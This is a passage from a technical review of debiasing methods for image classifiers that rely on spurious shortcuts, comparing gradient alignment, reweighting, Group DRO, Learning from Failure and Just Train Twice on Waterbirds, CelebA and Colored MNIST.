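If $\beta_s(2\rho-1)$ exceeds $\beta_c$, the margins of conflicting samples fall at first and their loss rises. The colour-and-shape model is an example, with $\beta_s = 16$ and $\beta_c = 1$, the squares of its factors 4 and 1. At ρ = 98%, the margin of an aligned sample initially rises at a rate of 8.2, while that of a conflicting sample falls at a rate of 7.2.

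The acceleration of the margins is always negative for aligned samples, so their gains slow down from the start. For conflicting samples, it is positive when the shortcut is strong enough. Fazla and Hashemi describe this as the minority group accelerating, but the margins of these samples may still be falling, in which case positive acceleration only means that they are falling more slowly. The result also covers only the start of training, so it does not show that the samples recover.

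Because the shortcut dominates the early loss, a single loss score cannot separate an image with a difficult bird from one with an unusual background. Fazla and Hashemi therefore score each image twice. They first train a deliberately biased network, giving more weight after each epoch to the samples with the lowest loss. They then freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to its outputs. This deliberately induces gradient starvation, since the second network has a low loss and receives little gradient on samples the biased network already classifies correctly. The average loss during the first stage measures how hard the shortcut is for each sample, and the average during the second measures how hard the intrinsic feature is. Earlier work had linked such accumulated losses to memorisation.

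The method keeps samples that score high on shortcut difficulty and fills the remaining places with aligned samples chosen by the second score. It then trains an ordinary ERM network on this subset. With 10% of the training data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced ERM on all the data, but average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On a version of Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 83.4%.

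Much of the gain may come from simple rebalancing. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, and the full training set contains 240 conflicting ones. If ranking by the first score selects all 240, ρ drops from 95% to about 50% before the final network is trained. A random subset balanced with the true group labels did slightly better on Waterbirds, at 92.7%, but much worse on Colored MNIST, at 71.7%.

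### Fitting the exceptions with a few neurons

Memorisation can make a shortcut permanent, because once the network has memorised a green zero, that image produces almost no gradient from which the network could learn shape. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect "spurious memorization" and looks for the part of the network responsible.

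You et al. trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with empirical risk minimisation (ERM). For each of the four groups, they found the channels, or "neurons", with the largest gradients or weights, set the top one, two or three to zero, and measured accuracy on the training images again. Accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points in the conflicting groups and by at most 2.15 points in the aligned groups. For waterbirds on land, a comparison of training and test images found that removing the top three changed training accuracy by 10.7 points but test accuracy by only 0.3. They conclude that a handful of neurons memorise conflicting samples.

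These percentages represent small numbers of images. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so 10.7 points is six images. The network also had not memorised most of the conflicting samples. Its training accuracy was 47.8% on landbirds on water and 69.6% on waterbirds on land, compared with more than 97% on the aligned groups. Groups with accuracy this low probably have many images near the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change the answer.

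You et al. also tried to counteract the memorisation. At each fine-tuning epoch, they made a copy of the network without the top 0.01% of its neurons and trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%, but they had also replaced cross-entropy with a squared-error loss in this stage. With cross-entropy, accuracy rose only to 71.3%, less than half the gain.

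### Did the network miss the intrinsic feature or ignore it?

Gradient starvation suggests that a biased network never properly learns the intrinsic feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the network usually does learn this feature, but its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

A network trained on a version of Waterbirds with no conflicting images had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds but still relied on the background when there was one.

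Deep Feature Reweighting keeps every layer of an ERM network except the last, which it replaces with a linear classifier trained on a small set with equal-sized groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which needs group labels for the whole training set, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. The new layer worked much better when trained on held-out images than on reused training images. Memorisation could explain this, because the features of a memorised image may indicate its label without encoding its shape.

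These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, so they could probably recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. For a fairer test of starvation, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random weights on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. At ρ = 95% and 99%, a new linear classifier recovered the harder object almost as well as a network trained on that object alone. At ρ = 100%, the classifier still did well when the object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. They report similarly good recovery on Colored MNIST.

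So the two accounts apply to different conditions. The XOR theorem describes a network with random initial weights, a hard task and almost no exceptions, and the car-and-truck failure fits those conditions. With more exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar find separate neurons for the signal and the shortcut, which Deep Feature Reweighting needs. Some key attributes can also disappear towards a network's last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. In their experiments, retraining on features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

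If the network has already learned the intrinsic feature, only the last layer needs retraining, which takes minutes but requires a balanced set with known groups. If the feature is missing, no last layer can supply it, and the rebalancing has to reach the earlier layers, preferably before the shortcut takes over. A mild correction would do little at that stage. In phase I of the XOR analysis, the shortcut grows at a rate proportional to ρ − ½. Raising the conflicting samples' share of the weight from 2% to 10% lowers ρ − ½ only from 0.48 to 0.40, while weighting the two groups equally lowers it to zero.

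Zhao and colleagues' training-order experiment falls between these cases. Gradient alignment in the second half of training repaired much but not all of the damage from starting with only aligned images. The experiment retrained every layer, so it cannot show how much shape information the network had when the rebalancing began.

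## How does gradient alignment rebalance training step by step?

Gradient alignment trains on every image but changes the weight of the aligned ones at each step. It builds on static reweighting, which keeps that weight fixed. The results below come from experiments where the researchers knew the true groups.

### Static reweighting

Let $N_A$ and $N_C$ be the numbers of aligned and conflicting images in the training set. Zhao and colleagues write the static objective as

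$$L_{\text{static}} = \sum_{i \in \text{aligned}} \frac{N_C}{\gamma N_A}\, \ell_i + \sum_{j \in \text{conflicting}} \ell_j$$

where γ is an adjustable setting. With γ = 1, the two groups have the same total weight. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%, each aligned image then has a weight of 1/49, or about 0.02. A larger γ makes the aligned images count for less.

The early gains in accuracy from static reweighting do not last. On Colored MNIST, Zhao and colleagues measured an unbiased accuracy of 87.9% at the best epoch and 79.2% at the last, by which point the method had lost more than half of its advantage over ERM. Accuracy also fell from 86.0% to 78.8% on Waterbirds and from 90.7% to 82.8% on CelebA. Changing γ did not stop the decline.

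Stopping at the best epoch would avoid the loss, but finding that epoch requires test data in which the shortcut is unrelated to the label. Such data is hard to collect without knowing the shortcut.

The decline occurs because the weights stay fixed while the network memorises the conflicting images. Once those images produce almost no gradient, a weight of 0.02 on the aligned images is no longer small enough to keep them from dominating the gradient.

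### Why fixed weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same fading in a simpler setting. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear effect on that number.

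By then the differently weighted networks also made similar predictions on individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different random starts agreed 78% of the time.

A small model has to make errors somewhere, and weights determine where. A large network can fit every training image, so it faces no such trade-off. With two classes, the loss of a well-classified image is about $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin. Multiplying this loss by a weight $w$ gives

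$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

which is the loss of an image whose margin is smaller by log $w$. A 49-fold weight is therefore worth 3.9 units of margin, and a 256-fold weight 5.5. That is a large difference early on. But cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger margins, so the margins go on growing while the difference stays the same.

Earlier theory shows that if a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin, however the training examples are weighted. That boundary depends only on where the training points are.

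The fading can take a long time. Practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before its predictions settled under extreme weights. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) preserved some of the weights' effect, probably because it limits the margins. Batch normalisation also did, for reasons they could not identify, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

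Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied fixed group weights on data with shortcuts. They weighted each of the four CelebA groups by the inverse of its size and trained networks of increasing width. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, but the error rose above 60% for networks wide enough to fit every training image.

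They explain this by counting how many images a network has to memorise. A network that uses the shortcut must memorise the conflicting images, while one that uses the intrinsic feature must memorise every image, aligned or conflicting, in which that feature is too noisy. If conflicting images are rare and the shortcut is clear, using the shortcut requires less memorisation, so training tends towards it. Their proof covers a linear model with ρ of at least 99.95%, so it does not establish the same outcome at 98%.

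Subsampling, unlike reweighting, reduces the number of images to memorise. It discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the training data, yet a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of only 15.1%. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that subsampling changed their networks' predictions when weighting did not.

Later work has refined this picture. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the fading formally, in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training is finite, weights can still affect how well a model generalises, partly through their effect on the margin.

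Subsampling is a natural alternative to gradient alignment, but Zhao and colleagues did not include it in their comparisons. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%, it would leave about 2,400 of the 60,000 images. They keep the aligned images because these are more varied and also contain the intrinsic feature.

### The algorithm

For each batch, gradient alignment follows five steps:

1. Run the network on the batch to get each image's loss and its probability $p$ for the correct class.
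2. Add up the contributions, 2 − 2p, separately for the aligned and the conflicting images. This gives $g_A$ and $g_C$.
3. Compute the contribution ratio $r$.
4. Multiply the loss of every aligned image by $r$ and leave the conflicting losses unchanged.
5. Update the network using the gradient of the weighted loss.

In symbols, at step $t$,

$$r^t = \frac{g_C^t}{\gamma\, g_A^t}, \qquad L_{\text{GA}}^t = \sum_{i \in A_t} r^t\, \ell_i + \sum_{j \in C_t} \ell_j$$

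Multiplying the aligned total by $r$ makes it equal to $g_C/\gamma$. The two groups therefore contribute equally at every step when γ = 1, while the conflicting images supply 62% of the combined total when γ = 1.6. Each step still needs only one forward and one backward pass.

Zhao and colleagues use γ = 1.6 on Colored MNIST and both Corrupted CIFAR10 sets, and 1.0 on Waterbirds and CelebA. They give no rule for choosing between these values, but report that results change little between 1.0 and 2.0. In the earlier version of the paper, values of 4 and 8 lowered accuracy on the second Corrupted CIFAR10 set. At γ = 8, the aligned images supply only a ninth of the total gradient contribution, so the network learns mostly from a few conflicting images.

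One detail matters for anyone who implements the method. Because $r$ depends on the network's predictions, software can either treat it as a constant or differentiate through it when computing the gradient. The papers do not specify which, but only a constant $r$ gives the intended balance. For well-fitted images, −log p is close to 1 − p, so the summed aligned loss is about $g_A/2$. Multiplying by $r$ then gives

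$$r \sum_{i \in A} \ell_i \approx \frac{g_C}{\gamma\, g_A} \cdot \frac{g_A}{2} = \frac{g_C}{2\gamma}$$

The aligned images no longer appear in the expression, so differentiating through $r$ would leave them with almost no influence on training once the network fits them well.

### One batch under both methods

The table uses the earlier batch of 251 aligned and 5 conflicting images, with γ = 1 and illustrative probabilities. The static weight is about 0.02 in every row.

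| State of the network | p, aligned | p, conflicting | Aligned total | Conflicting total | Aligned to conflicting, with static weights | r in gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.10 | 0.10 | 451.8 | 9.0 | 1 to 1 | 0.02 |
| Has learned colour | 0.99 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 1 to 98 | 1.95 |
| Has memorised the conflicting images | 0.90 | 0.999 | 50.2 | 0.01 | 100 to 1 | 0.0002 |

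The two methods are identical at the start because every image contributes equally and only the group sizes matter. They differ most in the last row. Each memorised image contributes only 0.002, so the aligned images outweigh the conflicting ones 100 to 1 even after static weighting. Gradient alignment lowers the aligned weight to 0.0002, which balances the two groups again.

In the middle row, $r$ is almost 2, so aligned images count for more than they would under ERM, even though Zhao and colleagues describe their method as reducing the weight of aligned samples. The formula does not keep $r$ below 1. If the network has already learned the shortcut, static reweighting counteracts it much more strongly than gradient alignment does.

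### Starting before or after the shortcut takes hold

The colour-and-shape model, with its output of $4 w_c c + w_s s$, shows what this means for learning. Let $S$ be the sum of 1 − p over the conflicting images. These images push the colour weight down by $4S$. Under gradient alignment, the aligned images push it up by $4S/\gamma$, whatever their own probabilities. The net changes in the two weights are proportional to

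$$\text{colour: } 4S\left(\frac{1}{\gamma} - 1\right) \qquad \text{shape: } S\left(\frac{1}{\gamma} + 1\right)$$

With γ = 1, the colour weight never changes, so a model that starts with a colour weight of zero learns only shape. If the model has already learned colour, the shape weight has to grow until it outweighs colour. With γ = 1.6, the colour weight falls as long as any conflicting image has a nonzero loss.

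Static reweighting reduces a learned colour weight faster than gradient alignment does. When aligned images have p = 99% and conflicting ones p = 1.7%, the margin of the conflicting images initially rises about eight times as fast under static reweighting as under gradient alignment with γ = 1, and about twice as fast as with γ = 1.6. But once the model has memorised the conflicting images and they have almost no gradient left, static reweighting, unlike gradient alignment, lets the aligned images increase the colour weight again.

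So in this simple model, gradient alignment is better at preventing a shortcut than at removing one. The training-order experiment on Colored MNIST fits this result. Zhao and colleagues ran it to test both curriculum learning, which starts with easy examples, and anti-curriculum learning, which starts with hard ones.

Starting with aligned images lowered the score by 8.2 points, as one would expect if gradient alignment removes a learned shortcut slowly. But a real network does not keep colour and shape in separate weights. A run that switched to static reweighting halfway through would have been a useful comparison. The 1.6-point gap between starting with conflicting images and using gradient alignment throughout is harder to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated runs of this experiment.

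### Shrinking gradients and empty batches

After weighting, the total contribution of a batch is $g_C(1 + 1/\gamma)$, so it shrinks as the network fits the conflicting images. With γ = 1, the memorised batch in the table contributes a total of 0.02, compared with about 50 under ERM. Plain gradient descent would almost stop at this point, even though the network could still improve on the aligned images.

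Zhao and colleagues use Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. If all gradients become a thousand times smaller, Adam's steps eventually return to roughly their former size. Training therefore continues with the two groups still balanced. Results with Adam may not carry over to plain gradient descent, where shrinking gradients would act more like early stopping.

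The ratio can also jump from one batch to the next. Suppose one of the five conflicting images in the memorised batch is still at p = 0.02, perhaps because it is badly written or mislabelled. The conflicting total rises from 0.01 to 1.97, and $r$ becomes about 200 times larger, which changes the weight of all 251 aligned images.

If a batch contains no conflicting images, $g_C$ is zero and so is $r$. The weighted loss of the whole batch is then zero. The chance of such a batch depends on ρ:

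| ρ on Colored MNIST | Conflicting images in the training set | Random batches of 256 with none |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1,200 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 600 | 8% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 28% |
| 99.95% | 30 | 88% |

The papers do not mention this case. At ρ = 99.5%, if the code follows the formula exactly, about 65 of the 235 batches in each epoch supply no gradient. Adam would still move the parameters a little on those batches, because it keeps a running average of earlier gradients.

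Skipping these batches wastes computation but may protect the model. Static reweighting would take a step based on 256 aligned images, with no conflicting images to counter the shortcut. At ρ = 99.95%, where most batches are empty, Zhao and colleagues report an unbiased accuracy of 53.9% for gradient alignment, 22.9% for static reweighting and 14.1% for ERM. Gradient alignment therefore still works when most batches are empty, although its accuracy is far below the 89.1% at ρ = 98%. Placing a few conflicting images in every batch would avoid empty batches, but the model would see those images more often and could memorise them faster.

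The scarcity of conflicting images is also why all classes share one ratio. Five conflicting images cannot cover ten digits, so separate ratios would often be zero. But with a shared ratio, a batch can be balanced overall and still unbalanced for a particular digit. If the conflicting images are all twos and sevens, the red zeros keep their full share of the weight, with no green zeros to offset them. Over many batches, digits whose conflicting images are easy to memorise will tend to get less weight from those images than other digits do.

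When there are several shortcuts, an image can align with one and conflict with another, so a single division into aligned and conflicting images is even cruder. *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations* (2024) instead divides the data into groups that each encourage different shortcuts, then adjusts the weights of the groups' losses during training to reduce conflicts between them.

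### What other methods use to set the weight

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced for object detection in 2017, multiplies each sample's loss by a power of 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, so easy samples count for less. This helps with conflicting images while they are still hard, but once the model has memorised them, they look easier than the aligned images. With an exponent of 2, an aligned image at p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and a memorised image at p = 0.999 has a weight of 0.000001. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments at ρ = 98%, focal loss reached 75.8% on Colored MNIST, only 2.2 points above ERM.

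Learning from Failure also weights samples one at a time, but by comparing two networks' losses. Zhao and colleagues argue that no such rule can keep the two groups balanced, because the right weight for a red zero depends on how much gradient the conflicting images contribute at that point in training.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) weights whole groups, but it targets the group with the highest average loss, so it responds to memorisation in the opposite way to gradient alignment. In the memorised batch, the average loss is about 0.105 for aligned images and 0.001 for conflicting ones. If these were the only two groups, Group DRO would concentrate on the aligned images, whereas gradient alignment reduces their weight to 0.0002.

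This helps explain why Group DRO depends on preventing memorisation. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to fit the CelebA training set perfectly, Group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. On Waterbirds, Group DRO still did better, with 76.9% against 60.0%. A much stronger L2 penalty stopped the networks from fitting every training image and raised Group DRO to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. ERM, which has no adaptive weights, fell to 37.8% and 21.3% under the same penalty, so the gains came from combining the penalty with adaptive weights.

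Gradient alignment seems to require less protection of this kind. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 points between the best and last epochs on both Colored MNIST and CelebA, compared with 8.7 and 7.8 points for static reweighting. The max-margin argument against fixed weights does not apply to gradient alignment, because its weights change with the predictions. However, no equivalent theorem shows where it converges, so the evidence for its stability comes from these experiments.

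The two earlier methods from object detection also set weights from gradients. The gradient harmonizing mechanism of Li and colleagues gives less weight to boxes whose gradient size is very common, without using groups. Equalization loss v2, by Tan and colleagues, balances object categories.

A running total like the one in equalization loss v2 would give gradient alignment a usable ratio even in an empty batch and dampen the jumps a single hard image can cause. But it would react more slowly as the network memorises the conflicting images, which is when static reweighting fails.

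## How are conflicting samples found when nobody has labelled them?

Gradient alignment requires knowing which samples conflict with the shortcut. When nobody has labelled them, most methods deliberately train a biased network and treat the samples it gets wrong as likely conflicts. On Colored MNIST, a network that relies on colour gets green zeros wrong when most zeros are another colour, so its errors can be used to find them even if nobody has noticed that colour is the shortcut.

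*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to justify this. Suppose the network follows the shortcut except in a fraction ε of cases. It then misclassifies a fraction ε of the aligned samples and 1 − ε of the conflicting ones, so the share of conflicting samples among its mistakes is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\rho)(1-\varepsilon) + \rho\,\varepsilon}$$

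At ρ = 98% and ε = 1%, conflicting samples make up 67% of the mistakes but only 2% of the training set. At ε = 5%, their share of the mistakes drops to 28%, because aligned samples are so numerous that even a small error rate on them produces many false positives.

The calculation also assumes that the network has not memorised the conflicting samples. Large networks soon memorise them, and the methods differ mainly in their approach to preventing this.

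### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues noticed that the two groups' losses move differently during training. The loss on aligned samples quickly falls to almost zero. The loss on conflicting samples rises at first, and starts to fall only once the aligned samples have almost none left. To keep a network biased, they train it with generalized cross-entropy instead of ordinary cross-entropy:

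$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad \nabla \ell_{\text{GCE}} = p^q\, \nabla \ell_{\text{CE}}$$

Here q is a setting between 0 and 1. The loss approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it equals 1 − p, which is half the gradient contribution.

The factor $p^q$ gives more weight to easy samples. At q = 0.7, the value Nam and colleagues use, an image with p = 0.99 keeps 99% of its cross-entropy gradient, while an image with p = 0.02 keeps 6%. In the earlier batch of 251 aligned and 5 conflicting images, after the network has learned colour, the factor lowers the conflicting images' gradient total from 9.8 to 0.6 and leaves the aligned images' total at 5.0. The aligned images therefore still contribute most of the gradient at that stage, which is the opposite of what gradient alignment aims for.

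The loss comes from research on training with wrong labels. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) wanted samples whose labels a network could not fit to have less influence on training. They kept q below 1 because training at q = 1 was extremely slow. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, a network trained at q = 1 reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, whereas one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% in seven.

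Learning from Failure trains a second, debiased network at the same time. This network uses cross-entropy, but multiplies each sample's loss by a relative-difficulty weight:

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and debiased networks. Suppose the debiased network has p = 0.7 on both a red zero and a green zero, while the biased network has p = 0.99 on the red one and 0.02 on the green one. The red zero gets a weight of 0.03 and the green zero 0.92. Nam and colleagues smooth the losses with a moving average to make training more stable.

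Learning from Failure depends on its first network being strongly biased. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99%, it reached 74.0% unbiased accuracy. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with cross-entropy instead of generalized cross-entropy, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than ERM. The cross-entropy network classified about half of the conflicting samples correctly, so its loss was a poor way to identify them. The network trained with generalized cross-entropy had close to chance accuracy on these samples.

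The weight becomes less selective during training. Once the debiased network fits a red zero as well as the biased one does, that image's weight rises to 0.5, while a green zero's weight cannot exceed 1. At ρ = 98%, the aligned samples then have about 25 times the total weight of the conflicting ones. This may partly explain why the method's accuracy declines late in training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 86.7% at the best epoch to 75.1% at the last on Colored MNIST, and from 84.4% to 61.0% on CelebA, where ERM finished at 71.0%.

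### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, keep ordinary cross-entropy and stop training the first network early. The samples this network misclassifies form the "error set", which they repeat many times in the final network's training data. On Waterbirds, stopping the first network after 40 to 60 epochs worked best. If it trains too long, it can fit every training sample, which leaves the error set empty.

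Liu and colleagues compared the error set with the true groups. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ERM does worst, but these made up only 49 of its roughly 257 images (19.1%). The paper's other figures imply that the set also contained about 69 landbirds on water and 136 waterbirds on water. So more than half of the set was aligned images, and about half of the 240 conflicting images were missing from it.

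The waterbirds on water are probably in the error set because of class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. They are still useful, because removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images.

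The main difficulty is choosing when to stop training. Liu and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, the method's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The worst-group accuracy of Learning from Failure fell even further on both datasets. A small labelled set is enough, since the method reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, but labelling even those requires knowing what the shortcut is.

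The error set can also be updated while the final network trains, using that network's own mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, but only 77.1% with updates every 10. As the final network becomes less biased, its mistakes become less useful for identifying the shortcut. Gradient alignment avoids this problem because it keeps the groups fixed, although it recalculates the weights at every step.

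### Confident-picking, peer networks and averaging

Zhao and colleagues give each sample a bias-conflicting score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that a biased network assigns to the sample's label. This is half the sample's gradient contribution in that network. If most zeros in the training set are red and the network memorises a green zero, the green zero's score drops almost to 0, like a red zero's. Some other methods instead use the norm of the full parameter gradient, or a sample's influence on its own loss.

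Their first defence is confident-picking, which trains the biased network only on samples whose p exceeds a threshold η. Zhang and Sabuncu had used a similar rule against wrong labels, in a version of their loss that gives no gradient to samples below a threshold. But a few conflicting samples can still cross the threshold. The network then trains on them at every epoch and memorises them more firmly.

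Zhao and colleagues therefore train two biased networks side by side, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The two are unlikely to memorise all the same samples, so a disagreement between them is suspicious. They call this peer-picking:

| First network | Second network | Update |
|---|---|---|
| p above η | p above η | Both networks learn the sample |
| p at or below η | p at or below η | Neither network uses the sample |
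| p above η | p at or below η | The first network unlearns the sample |
| p at or below η | p above η | The second network unlearns the sample |

Unlearning here means gradient ascent. The network takes a step that raises its loss on the sample, which lowers p.

The last measure is to average the scores over training, which they call epoch-ensemble. With E epochs, the final score of sample $i$, as Zhao and colleagues define it, is

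$$s_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(1 - \frac{\dot p_i^{\,e} + \ddot p_i^{\,e}}{2}\right)$$

where $\dot p$ and $\ddot p$ are the two networks' probabilities for the correct class after epoch $e$. Averaging removes the need to choose a stopping time. If both networks have p = 0.02 on a green zero for the first quarter of training and p = 0.99 afterwards, its score is 0.25. That still ranks it well above a red zero that the networks learned at once.

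Samples with a score of at least τ = 0.8 go into the conflicting group. The green zero in the example would miss this cutoff. To reach it, the image would have to stay at p = 0.02 for about 80% of training, so averaging cannot replace the other defences.

The right value of η depends on the number of classes and the difficulty of the task. Zhao and colleagues use 0.5 for Colored MNIST, 0.1 for Corrupted CIFAR10 and 0.9 for Waterbirds and CelebA. If η is too low, the networks train on conflicting samples and memorise them. If it is too high, they ignore difficult aligned samples, which then look conflicting. Results changed little around the chosen values of η and τ on Colored MNIST, the only dataset on which Zhao and colleagues checked this.

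The algorithm also can't start from untrained networks with η = 0.5. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, so no image passes the threshold and neither network learns anything. Zhang and Sabuncu point out a similar problem with their truncated loss. A short warm-up on all the images would be one solution.

### How good does the identification have to be?

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are conflicting, and recall is the share of conflicting samples that a method flags. Average precision combines the two by ranking all samples by score and averaging the precision as the cutoff moves down the list. A random ranking would score about 2% on Colored MNIST at ρ = 98% and 1% on CelebA at ρ = 99%.

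Zhao and colleagues compared seven ways of scoring samples, then ran gradient alignment with each. For the alignment runs, they used cutoffs that gave similar precision (roughly 79% on CelebA and between 91% and 99.9% on Colored MNIST), so the differences in accuracy mostly reflect differences in recall.

| Scoring method | Average precision, Colored MNIST | Recall | Unbiased accuracy | Average precision, CelebA | Recall | Unbiased accuracy |
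|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.0 | 0.8 | 49.2 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 78.9 |
| Early stopping | 45.6 | 2.2 | 58.9 | 47.9 | 20.6 | 86.2 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 37.0 | 23.4 | 76.6 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 84.2 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, averaged | 89.3 | 45.7 | 86.3 | 52.1 | 27.3 | 86.2 |
| Plain network, averaged | 53.8 | 5.5 | 62.7 | 46.5 | 16.2 | 82.8 |
| Confident-picking, averaged | 95.0 | 67.9 | 88.9 | 61.5 | 39.6 | 87.9 |
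| Full method with two networks | 98.8 | 84.8 | 89.5 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 89.1 |

ERM reached 73.6% on Colored MNIST and 77.4% on CelebA, so on Colored MNIST gradient alignment with poor scores was far worse than no correction. With a recall of 0.8%, the plain network found about ten of the 1,200 conflicting images, so about 95% of random batches contain no flagged image and supply no gradient. In the remaining batches, the method gives undiscovered green zeros the same low weight as red zeros.

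Scores with higher average precision don't always lead to higher accuracy. On Colored MNIST, early stopping had a higher average precision than generalized cross-entropy but led to much lower accuracy, because it found far fewer conflicting images at high precision. The benefit of higher recall also levels off. Raising recall from 68% to 85% added only 0.6 points of accuracy, and the final accuracy was about the same as with the true groups.

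Precision was nearly constant in this comparison, so its effect has to be calculated separately. At the start of training with γ = 1, gradient alignment gives half the total weight to the flagged group. If every flagged image is conflicting, conflicting images get about 50% of the weight. At the 79% precision of the CelebA experiment they get about 40%, and at 20% precision only about 10%, so most of the weight still goes to images that fit the shortcut. Recall determines how many different conflicting images share their portion of the weight, and so how quickly the network can memorise them. Zhao and colleagues prioritised precision when they set τ to 0.8.

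With that cutoff, the full method works much better on synthetic data than on more natural images:

| Dataset | ρ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 99.5% | 70.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 99.6% | 92.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first set | 95% | 96.3% | 92.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first set | 99.5% | 76.0% | 94.8% |
| Waterbirds | 95% | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| CelebA | 99% | 79.1% | 50.0% |

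On Colored MNIST, recall improves as conflicting images become rarer, probably because the biased networks have fewer exceptions to learn from. On Corrupted CIFAR10, precision falls as conflicting images become rarer, because even a few false alarms are a lot compared with only 250 conflicting images.

The strength of the shortcut probably also varies more between natural images. In Fazla and Hashemi's model of early training, the margins of aligned samples slow down more than those of otherwise similar conflicting samples, by an amount proportional to the strength of the shortcut in the image. A bird on a nondescript background would therefore be hard to assign to either group from how the network learns it.

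### Biased networks that never see the real images

A network cannot memorise conflicting samples that are not in its training data. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) keep them out by using a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They train it on the biased dataset, where nearly all waterbirds are on water, so the waterbirds it generates are mostly on water too. They then train a classifier only on these synthetic images, 1,000 per class, run it on the real training set and flag the images it misclassifies.

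With these groups, Group DRO reached 90.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% with true group labels. Ciranni and colleagues also used the classifier as the biased network in Learning from Failure, which gave 91.6%. Training the diffusion model is slow, taking about 14 hours on BFFHQ, a dataset of 19,200 face photographs.

They report that the classifier assigned 89% of images to the correct group on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. Labelling every image as aligned would score higher, at 95% and 99.5%. An 11% error rate on Waterbirds means about 527 mistakes, so even if the classifier found all 240 conflicting images, only about 31% of the images it flagged would be conflicting. Group DRO evidently worked despite these errors.

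More selective flagging seemed to help when conflicting samples were rarer. When Ciranni and colleagues flagged only the misclassified images with unusually high loss, accuracy on conflicting test images in BFFHQ rose from 71.4% to 74.7%, while worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds barely changed, at 90.8%.

An earlier paper, *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024), used a biased network's internal features instead of its mistakes. It trained the network with generalized cross-entropy, fitted a boundary around the typical features of each class, and treated images outside the boundary as conflicting. Other methods cluster gradients instead of features. On Waterbirds, the anomaly detection method had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for Just Train Twice. Zhao and colleagues' precision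 and recall give an F1 score of 0.71, though on a class-balanced version of the dataset.

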